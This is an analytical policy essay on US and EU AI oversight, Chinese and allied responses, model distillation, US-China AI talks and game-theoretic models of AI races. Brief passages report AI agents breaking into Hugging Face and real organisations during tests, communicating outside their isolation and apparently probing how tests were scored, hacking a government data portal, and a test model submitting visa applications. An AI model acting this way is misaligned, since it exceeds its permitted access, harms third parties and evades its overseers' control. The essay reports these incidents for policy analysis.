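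Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." At the ceremony, Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the signatories agreed that, as the technology develops, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### The Super Intelligence Force

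On 4 October Trump created a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Its chair, Jay Clayton, leads it with Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, and two other officials, Andrew Ferguson and Scott Kupor. Vance and Bessent are also members, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

Trump asked the group to ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" while protecting Americans' interests. Within 120 days, the group must weigh AI's benefits against its dangers, review existing laws and advise on how to respond to threats such as cyberattacks that use AI. Under its charter, it must also avoid overregulation that could stifle innovation and competition, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Asianet Newsable.

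The members adopted the charter at their first official meeting, on 15 October, which started the 120-day clock and set the deadline in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the members asked the president's science advisers to study three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biological security and other "dual-use" applications, and "model control and accountability". They discussed no new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Bloomberg reported.

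They did warn the companies in the same week that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents or failures to correct them. Michael is to build a system for developers to give the government early notice of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. That case has little to do with Chinese hackers and shows how far the officials' concerns had spread since April.

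The task force has made no rules, so it is unclear what it could do to a company that ignored its warning. But companies have reason to listen, because the government can withhold contracts or send another letter like the one Anthropic received in June.

On 3 December members of the task force met the signatories to set dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company was to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January it was to have minimum internal standards, and it would "aim" to have its board committee review compliance. The dates make the promises easier to check, since the public can see in January whether OpenAI, for example, has hired an auditor. But the companies will settle their own standards about two weeks before the task force is due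 to make its recommendations, so officials who want binding rules will have to explain why those standards are not good enough.

### The European comparison

The European Union had chosen binding rules before Mythos became known. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Makers of the most capable models have extra duties, because the act treats these models as a possible "systemic risk" to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

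Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties, which require companies to consider dangers including hacking, loss of control and biological weapons. It doesn't have to show that a foreign army might benefit from a model before it acts. It can demand documents, evaluate the model itself, require the company to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

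| Measure | Binds developers? | Main risks | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June | No | Hacking | Before release to trusted partners |
| US directive of 12 June | Yes, but only Anthropic, for 18 days | Use of hacking skills by foreign powers | After release |
| US accord of 29 September | No | Hacking, biological and chemical threats, models that act on their own | Training and deployment |
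| EU AI Act | Yes | Health, safety, security, rights and society | Before and after release |

The European example shows that a government can regulate frontier AI without a cyber alarm. It is weaker evidence of what Washington would have done without one, because Europe has no developer that matches the leading American companies and so gives up less of a lead when it slows them down. Europe also has the power to withdraw a model, but the government that forced a leading model off the market in 2026 was the American one, despite its reputation for light regulation.

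### Weighing the two readings

One interpretation of these events is that cyber risk made AI oversight possible when other AI risks had not. The timing supports this. The administration opposed AI safety rules when it took office, but it began designing a review of new models within weeks of Mythos, and the June order and June directive were both about hacking. Once officials had accepted that some models needed examining, they turned to biological threats and loss of control.

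Broader safety concerns had already led Biden to obtain voluntary testing commitments in 2023. The cyber alarm revived part of that approach under a president who had wanted to end it, probably because Bessent could describe hacking as a threat to banks and the state. An argument about biased decisions would have been much less likely to persuade Bessent or the NSA.

The other reading is that rivalry with China kept the oversight voluntary. Trump said nearly as much on 21 May, and the change to the order fits his explanation. The review window went from 90 days to 30, as one would expect if he was worried about losing time. If he had simply disliked regulation, he might have deleted the review.

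However, this administration would have been unlikely to propose mandatory testing even if China had no AI industry. Vance had opposed AI regulation in Paris more than a year before Mythos, Clayton thinks existing laws are enough, and the companies had commercial reasons to prefer promises to laws. Rivalry gave the administration a strong public argument for a position it mostly held already, but was probably not decisive by itself.

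Rivalry also led to the toughest action of the year, the June directive, which Commerce justified by the danger that Chinese or Russian military intelligence would use the models. Fear of a foreign rival therefore made officials reluctant to delay American developers but willing to restrict who could use their products. None of the American measures limited what a company could train. Anthropic lost 18 days of sales of its best models but could keep building new ones during that time.

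The two readings are compatible, because the alarm increased the government's power over individual companies much more than it produced general rules. Officials can now ask for early access, expect incident reports and threaten to restrict a model, while companies have no published standard for when a model is safe enough to release. This suits a government that wants to react quickly to a new hacking tool, but it is a poor way to make every developer take the same care, since a company can't know whether its competitors have had to make the same promises.

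## How China and US allies have responded

The June directive barred all foreigners from two American models, whether they worked for the Chinese army or a Canadian hospital. If the security dilemma works as Jervis described, steps like this should make other governments feel less safe and push them to acquire the same abilities. But governments may have already planned some of what they did after April 2026. The best evidence of a reaction is therefore a new measure that officials or companies justify by citing American actions.

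### Tulongfeng and Yitianzhen

The most prominent Chinese response came from a company, 360 Security Technology, which presented two AI systems at a conference in Beijing on 24 June, eleven weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to The Straits Times' *China's 360 says it has developed tools to match Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Tulongfeng searches software for vulnerabilities on its own, and Yitianzhen automates defence and the response to break-ins. Zhou Hongyi, the company's founder, called Tulongfeng "China's version of Mythos".

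The company claimed that Tulongfeng had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, of which the Chinese authorities had confirmed 105, or about 3%. Reuters could not verify either number. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that nobody had tested the system independently. Even if the count is accurate, it is a poor measure of skill because it may include many trivial flaws. The figures also cover only finding flaws, not building working attacks.

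Zhou admitted that Chinese models were 20 to 30% behind in "base capability". To try to make up the difference, 360 uses agents that combine a weaker model with automated tools and the knowledge of its security staff. This approach could plausibly find flaws, since Epoch AI judged that models before Mythos were already good at that, but it is much less convincing as proof that 360 has matched Mythos.

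The Chinese state now knows about the 105 confirmed flaws. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their own products to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid researchers to share details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. A foreign software company can't tell from 360's announcement whether any of the flaws are in its products, or what Chinese officials will do with them.

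Zhou's reasons closely match what the security dilemma predicts. He warned of "one-way transparency", in which Americans could use Mythos to search Chinese systems for flaws while Chinese companies had nothing comparable. He argued that nuclear weapons had prevented nuclear war because both sides had them, and that China needed an "equivalent strategic deterrent capability" in AI hacking. Commerce had justified the June directive as a way to keep foreign military intelligence from using the models, but Zhou cited it as proof that Washington wanted an "absolute monopoly" on AI hacking. Commerce lifted the controls six days after his speech, so he was at least partly wrong, but he had already used a defensive US measure to argue for a Chinese weapon.

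His nuclear comparison is weak because a country can't show off a secret software flaw the way it can a bomb. He was also selling a product. He sits on China's top political advisory body, which does not make policy, and his speech was not a government statement. State media had expressed similar unease, describing Mythos's "unprecedented cyberattack capabilities". OODA Loop's *China’s Mythos Moment* (2026) treats 360's launch as Beijing's response, and as a sign that the state thinks AI vulnerability discovery deserves public investment. That may be true, but the article's evidence is the company's announcement and its unverified numbers.

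### Older Chinese plans

China was working on automated hacking long before Mythos. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which computer programs attacked and repaired one another's software without human help. China held its own version the next year and repeated it several times, with the army increasingly involved. Zhou was already complaining in 2017 that Chinese researchers were taking the software flaws they found to hacking contests abroad, and he said the flaws should stay in China. The following year, the government stopped researchers from going to such contests.

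This history is evidence of a security dilemma over a decade but not over a few months, because the American demonstration that China responded to took place in 2016. Mythos probably affected how quickly 360 launched its tools and certainly affected how it advertised them, but it is unlikely to have created China's interest in them.

China's effort to make its own chips also predates the cyber alarm. Beijing had been trying to build a chip industry for years before Washington began restricting sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and the restrictions have given it a strong reason to continue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was placing few orders even for Nvidia's H200, the best American chip it could buy with a licence, because it wanted to develop its own (*The Straits Times, Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent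 says*).

### General AI or widespread AI

Whether China is racing depends partly on what it wants from AI. Those who think it mainly wants widespread use can point to the "AI Plus" plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, published in August 2025. The plan aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% use by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but it sets no date for building AGI. The small number of H200 orders also fits this view. A government that expected superintelligence within two years, and thought the winner would dominate the world, would probably want every good chip it could get now, even if that did some harm to its own chip makers.

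There is also evidence that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a term that can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which have very different implications. Some Chinese companies have stated their aims more clearly. DeepSeek's founder has described AGI as his goal, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Alibaba was then spending 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years on AI and cloud computing.

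This evidence suggests that the Chinese state's main policy is to spread the use of AI, while several companies aim to build AGI. That could change quickly, because both goals require data centres, engineers and better models. Outsiders would have more reason to suspect a state-led race to AGI if Beijing concentrated its chips in one or two secret training projects.

For AI hacking the difference matters less, since either goal would produce models that are fairly good at it.

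### The distillation warning

In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, warned that AI companies based in China were getting ahead partly by using distillation to copy American frontier models, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026). Townsend describes the technique as an "attack" that is also meant to reveal how a model reasons.

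In practice, a company opens many accounts with an American developer and gives the developer's model large numbers of carefully chosen tasks, such as programming problems. It collects the answers, ideally with the reasoning that led to them, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves the company much of the trial and error that went into the original model.

American companies had complained before Mythos that Chinese developers were distilling their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had done so. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The NSA and FBI joined the September warning, which turned a complaint about broken terms of service into one about national security.

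Defenders of the Chinese companies can argue that distillation is a normal technique, which American developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. They can also point out that those developers trained on huge amounts of other people's writing, often without permission. These are reasonable points about fairness, but they don't settle whether copying helps a rival catch up, which is what the agencies care about.

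How much a Chinese company gains by copying an American model's outputs depends on when the model goes on sale. If the American company waits four months after finishing the model to sell it, and the Chinese company then needs three months to copy it, the Chinese company is seven months behind. If the American company sells the model at once, the gap shrinks to three months. If it never sells the model or gives outsiders access, there are no outputs to copy, and the Chinese company has to find the methods itself.

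By holding back Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave defenders time and denied copiers the outputs of its best model. Safeguards on a public model do less to prevent copying. They may stop a copier from collecting working exploits, but if hacking skill comes from general coding skill, the copier can still learn some of it from ordinary programming answers.

A company that relies on distillation will struggle to overtake the model it is copying, and it still needs chips for training. Distillation can therefore shorten an American lead without ending it.

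### How large the gap is

Estimates of the American lead vary partly because they measure different things. The most useful estimate for AI hacking comes from the British institute's tests. The Decoder reported a forecast by Jie Tang, founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, who expected a Chinese model of the Mythos class before the first quarter of 2027, less than nine months after Anthropic's announcement.

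| Who | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking by GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, against the best closed models | Four to seven months |
| IAPS | Chinese and American models in general | About seven months |
| Jie Tang | First Chinese model of the Mythos class, a forecast | Under nine months |
| Zhou Hongyi | "Base capability" of Chinese and American models | 20 to 30% |
| Scott Bessent | Chinese and American chips | "Probably many years" |

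Tang and Zhou both had products to promote, and Bessent was defending his government's policy. Zhou's percentage can't be converted into months without knowing how he measured it. AISI and IAPS had no Chinese product to sell, and their figures are close.

Chinese companies can be years behind in making chips but only months behind in models because they don't depend entirely on Chinese chips. They can buy older American chips, rent computing power in other countries, train efficiently and copy others' work. On 16 November the Commerce Department tried to stop the renting by restricting Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. If it works, the gap in models could widen, though probably only after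 Chinese developers finish the training they have already paid for.

The rule came while the US government was investigating possible smuggling of AI chips, so officials had reasons for it besides hacking. Four days later, however, Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using. Zhou had made a similar argument in June, saying China needed its own hacking AI because America had it.

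### What the suspension meant for allies

The June directive made no exception for America's allies, although they depend on American models and, unlike China, share intelligence with the United States. On 22 June, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies told organisations that they had months to prepare. At the time, citizens of four of the five countries could not lawfully use two of the most capable defensive tools without an American licence.

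At first Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, so allies were no worse off than Americans. On 26 June Commerce let trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again, but a British water company had to wait four more days, even though it may run much the same software as an American one.

Access had already depended on American decisions before then. Anthropic chose Glasswing's launch partners, and all those it named were American. Even Britain's AI Security Institute needed Anthropic's consent to test Mythos Preview. Although the European Union can order a dangerous model off its market, it can't make an American company supply a model that the US government has told the company to withhold.

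The eighteen-day suspension of two new models probably did little direct harm. It was more worrying for allies that Commerce had cut them off overnight with a single letter and could do so again.

Calls for domestic AI were already common before the suspension. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres, and that November France and Germany held a summit on reducing Europe's digital dependence. The suspension gave supporters of these projects a much better example. But Britain's extra money for its Sovereign AI Unit in October continued a policy from 2025, so it is weak evidence that the suspension changed anyone's plans.

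Allies also have to worry about harm from American models. OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Even perfect access to OpenAI's models would not have protected Australia from that incident.

### How dependence can turn into competition

*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) offers a way to think about what allies and rivals might do next. It defines AI sovereignty as the extent to which a country independently controls its AI technology, and compares it with air power. A country that buys foreign fighter jets relies on a foreign supplier, and one that flies from another country's airfields can lose access to them.

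One measure of a country's AI sovereignty is the share of its AI computing power that comes from its own sources. A country that uses eight units of computing power, two of them its own, has a sovereignty of 25% and would lose three quarters of its computing power if its supplier cut it off. If it built two more units at home and kept the foreign ones, its share would rise to 40%, and a cut-off would leave it with four units instead of two. A second measure is how many of the frontier models available to a country are its own.

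Their model is a diagram of causes and effects. The part that concerns dependence works roughly like this:

1. A country's demand for AI grows until it runs short of something at home, such as chips, electricity, water or skilled workers.
2. It can keep growing by using foreign models and data centres, but the supplier may withdraw them.
3. To reduce that risk, it invests in its own supply.
4. If a rival judges its own safety by comparing AI power, it sees this investment as a threat and invests more too.
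5. Each country can also try to weaken the other, for example with export controls, cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. That gives both another reason to want their own supply.

On 1 March 2026 Iran physically attacked two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A country that builds more data centres at home to avoid depending on others therefore also gives an enemy more targets.

Clancy and Naugle think some countries may rely on allies instead of seeking AI sovereignty, so the loop does not have to end in an arms race. This seems the likelier choice for most American allies, partly because of the delays in the model. A government can order chips faster than it can build a power station or train engineers, so an ally that started building in June 2026 would still need American AI models for years. If an ally did become more independent, Washington would have less reason to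 treat that as a threat than if China did.

An ally could also run a Chinese open-weight model, which no foreign government can switch off once the ally has downloaded it. US Cyber Command already tests such models alongside American ones. A cut-off meant to keep American AI away from China could make Chinese AI more attractive to US allies, though they would have to check it carefully for hidden faults.

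Clancy and Naugle describe their model as preliminary and have not yet turned it into a numerical simulation. It also suits hacking less well than some other kinds of AI power, because they assume that a country's power depends on its total computing capacity, and searching software for flaws takes fairly little of it. A small country could be a serious hacking threat and still score very low on their measures.

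### The US-China dialogue

Washington and Beijing have held talks on AI despite their rivalry. In September 2026 Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two governments' first AI talks of Trump's second term, during trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive".

Trump and President Xi Jinping then met in Washington on 25 September and agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House expected the dialogue to meet by November. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House also claimed that both leaders had agreed to call the technology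 "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry continued to call it AI.

The incident channel could help with accidental intrusions by AI agents, a problem that Buchanan's account of the cybersecurity dilemma did not include. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid by accident, Beijing might think it was under attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' preview of the November summit, thought it was unclear how either government would assure the other that such an intrusion was not deliberate.

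A phone call to say the attack was an accident would not be enough to convince the other side, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. The claim would be more convincing if it came with technical details that let the other side find and remove the agents. An attacker would be reluctant to share those details, and an honest government might be too if they revealed how its best models work.

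The two sides also have to decide what counts as an incident, which could be a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a model that escaped its developer's control. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed starting with this question. It cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators who said there had been too little time for specifics in September. It called for the November talks to define serious risks and settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what happens if a side fails to report. It also called for more countries to have a say.

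Bessent's plans overlapped with this. On 10 November he said the two sides expected to set up the channel and compare good ways to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, who opposes giving up safety rules for speed, wanted the talks to then address what developers must do before they release a system. That would be a larger step, since governments can compare tests without requiring developers to pass them.

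Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip restrictions. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a warm meeting of about an hour. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that AI should never carry out major military actions without a human involved. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found that neither side had put this in a written statement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reported that the Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI "under human control".

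The understanding would cover more than the one President Biden reached with Xi in November 2024, which concerned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but Biden and Xi put theirs in writing. The new one would also leave out most of the hacking that worries governments, because spies do it in peacetime and neither country is likely to call it a major military action.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, thought Trump was willing to allow the talks because he was confident America was ahead. This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's expectation that a lead would make agreement easier. But neither country has so far accepted any limit on developing AI, and Chan thought an arms control treaty very unlikely in the foreseeable future. In Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation", although Fox News reported him saying that he and Xi both wanted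 regulations.

It is unclear whether the dialogue due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed a meeting for the 27th. Three days before then, Caixin still described it as planned for November. UDN also said the original commitment was to meet before the end of the year, so the two sides could still fulfil it in December, when Trump and Xi expect to see each other at the G20 summit in Miami.

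## Whether competition speeds up dangerous development

The talks between Washington and Beijing have not limited how fast anyone may develop AI. How much that matters depends on how competition affects development. People who think competition is harmful often treat two claims as one, that it makes AI advance faster and that it makes developers less careful. But a company could hurry and still test every model thoroughly, or it could neglect safety and make little progress. The two problems also need different remedies. Mandatory testing could stop a careless release without slowing research much, but if AI improves faster than anyone can learn to control it, even careful companies will have systems they can't control.

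### Faster progress

Economic research cited in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found an inverted U, in which more competition increases innovation up to a point and then reduces it. A company without rivals can wait, while one that is far behind may give up.

Competition probably affects release dates more directly than it affects capabilities. A developer that hears of a rival's launch can release a finished model weeks earlier than planned, but it still needs time to train a new one. Earlier releases may still speed up later progress, because they bring in money for the next model and give competitors outputs to copy.

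Rivalry between states can also lead governments to fund research, as it did in the 1980s. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason and understand ordinary language. Many Americans feared that Japan would take over the computer industry as it was taking over the car industry. In 1983 DARPA launched the Strategic Computing Initiative, which was meant to produce a self-driving army vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage battles. DARPA spent about $1 billion on it over ten years, according to *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history by Alex Roland and Philip Shiman. DARPA's managers had their own reasons for wanting a large computing programme, but the Japanese project made it easier to persuade Congress to fund one.

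The money supported useful work, including early research on self-driving vehicles, but it did not produce machine intelligence. Computers were too slow, and the methods of the time were too brittle. In 1987 a new head of DARPA's computing office, who thought AI was unpromising, cut its funding sharply. Japan's project also ended without producing the machines Americans had feared.

In 1984 the computer scientists Severo Ornstein and Brian Smith and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman also warned that the initiative would encourage the armed forces to trust unreliable computers with decisions in war. The technology mostly failed before anyone could test that prediction.

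The case shows that fear of a rival can raise spending on AI, even when the rival proves much less threatening than it seemed. It is weaker evidence that spending speeds up progress, because researchers then lacked methods that improved reliably with more computing power. Today's developers have such methods, so extra money is more likely to produce a more capable model. But most of the money now comes from private investors, who would probably want a return on it even if China had no AI industry.

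### Trading safety for speed

The second claim, that competition makes developers less careful, has a simple mathematical form. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four rules:

1. Each team has a fixed capability, *c*. It chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
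2. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score wins.
3. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
4. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At enmity 0, it does not mind who wins. At enmity 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

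If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team wins. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At enmity 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. At enmity 0.4, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster.

The formula comes from the second team's incentive to overtake the leader. Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 0.4 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. To win, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, giving it just under a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it has a 50% chance of an outcome worth 0.6 to it, which averages 0.3, so it gains nothing by overtaking. It would gain if the leader chose a higher safety level, so 0.5 is the highest level the leader can choose without giving the second team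 a reason to overtake.

The formula partly supports both sides of the argument about racing. In this model, as Aschenbrenner argued, a bigger lead lets the leader be more careful, but halving enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. A policy that doubled both the lead and enmity would therefore achieve nothing, which is a problem for export controls if Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China down.

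Enmity could even exceed 1 if a government thought defeat was worse than a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors leave out this case, but it is plausible. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage from *Superintelligence Strategy* that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects to build artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those projects could compete at the frontier today, which in this model makes the race less dangerous.

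### When more information raises the risk

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can be more dangerous when they know more about capabilities. They compared three cases: teams know no one's capabilities, only their own, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams at enmity 1. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and the maximum in the first column, so skill usually matters more than cutting corners when the maximum is high.

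| Maximum capability | No team knows any | Each knows its own | All are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A team that doesn't know its own capability has to choose one safety level whether it is ahead or behind, and if it is far ahead, cutting corners adds danger for no benefit. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks. When each team knows only its own capability, though, a reckless winner is fairly rare, because a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners if they can see that they are close in capability.

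However, making capabilities public can reduce the risk when cutting corners matters a lot and enmity is lower. With a maximum capability of 0.5 and enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

Openness about AI can make competition more dangerous. Public test scores help governments notice dangerous models, but they also show each developer how close its competitors are. If an inspector proved that two rivals were nearly level, both could become less careful, unless an agreement stopped them from acting on that information.

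Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that much depends on luck. In their model, a higher performance score only improves the odds of winning, whereas in the original model the highest score always wins. They call a race more decisive when a small lead makes victory much more likely. For example, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when their measure of decisiveness is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20.

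If luck matters a lot, a team gains little by cutting corners, so the race is safer. Publishing capabilities then tends to reduce the danger further, because teams that discover a wide gap compete less hard. In one example, public information becomes the more dangerous kind only when decisiveness exceeds 6.

The history of the atomic bomb illustrates both effects. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could be sure that more effort would produce a weapon, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb was possible. The United States then spent heavily to build one and tested it in 1945, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Better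 knowledge of the physics had intensified the race. The race might have been less intense if the Americans had known more about their rival, since Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

The frontier AI race looks fairly decisive, because developers can often predict that a larger training run will produce a better AI system. But a new method can still let a trailing developer overtake the leader, and nobody has measured decisiveness for AI. The theoretical model therefore can't show whether publishing test scores makes today's race safer.

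### The rival that is almost close enough

*Racing to the Precipice* models development as one decision followed by one result. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) instead models two states that learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy what it has, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. This changes two of the lessons from the earlier model.

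In the simpler model, a close race is always more dangerous than one with a clear leader. Stafford and colleagues found that this holds if the states are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then waits unless it catches up. But if hostility is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it will gamble on a technology it doesn't understand, because it expects the leader to master the technology first and thinks it will lose if it waits. If it catches up, the shared risk falls, because it now has a chance of winning without the gamble.

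The model suggests that a slightly longer lead over China is not always safer, which is awkward for people who want to keep China behind. A lead of several years might persuade Beijing that cutting corners was pointless, but a lead of seven months, combined with great hostility, might leave China most tempted to do so. The model can't establish whether seven months is that dangerous distance.

Their other result is that safety research can increase the risk a government takes. Suppose the best version of a technology has a 40% chance of causing a disaster, so a government uses a weaker version with a 5% chance. If researchers then cut the risk of the best version to 20%, the government may decide that version is worth using. Its risk would then rise from 5% to 20%, even though the technology had become safer. Economists call this risk compensation.

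Something similar could happen with AI if a company gave its agents access to more systems because it had a better way to monitor them. Safety research is still worth doing despite risk compensation, since a large enough improvement reduces the danger overall. But the possibility of risk compensation is a good reason to agree in advance how much risk is acceptable, so that better safeguards do not simply lead to riskier releases.

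### An experiment with paired players

In these models, people calculate their best choice. Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a race game played for money. They recruited participants online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, each playing a company competing with one other company.

In every round, both players chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player one step forward and an unsafe one moved the player one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in each round:

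| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last, so players couldn't plan for the final one. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, and tied players shared it. But a winning or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had made unsafe choices half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

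The researchers registered two predictions before collecting the data, and both failed. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a separate test of their appetite for risk did not predict who would choose unsafe development.

The finding in the paper's title came from a later search through the data. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. When a player was level in the race and had just chosen safe development, the odds of an unsafe choice were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made one. Players whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

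The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played safe, the one behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these patterns do not establish cause and effect.

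The experiment also can't show that competition makes people careless, because every player had a rival and no comparison group developed the same technology alone. The stakes also differed from those of a real AI race, where a disaster could hurt everyone. An unsafe player risked only their own winnings, and apart from the setbacks, both players earned more per round if both were unsafe. Han received funding for the study from the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, though the paper reports its failed predictions openly.

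The imitation result is still useful because it suggests that one visible act of caution or recklessness can affect what a competitor does next. To explain it, the researchers simulated a population in which players copied more successful strategies. When the maximum risk was 10%, players who were always unsafe did best. At 60%, the best strategy was to begin unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90% it was to begin safe and then copy. The simulation matched the broad pattern in the data, but the best fit required a lot of random behaviour.

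War games add more realistic detail. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about the AI race, usually four teams play governments such as the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI over four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Such games can reveal choices that a two-button experiment leaves out, but their results depend heavily on the rules their designers write.

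### The break-ins and pauses of 2026

The best example of a company behaving as the models predict came before the cyber alarm. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous AI systems. It had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

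That is close to the formula in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader takes full precautions only if its lead is large enough. The policy took effect six weeks before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so public alarm about the model did not cause it. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April also fits the formula, because the company believed it was ahead.

The events of the summer fit less well. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Anadolu Agency reported that on 30 July Anthropic disclosed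 that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April.

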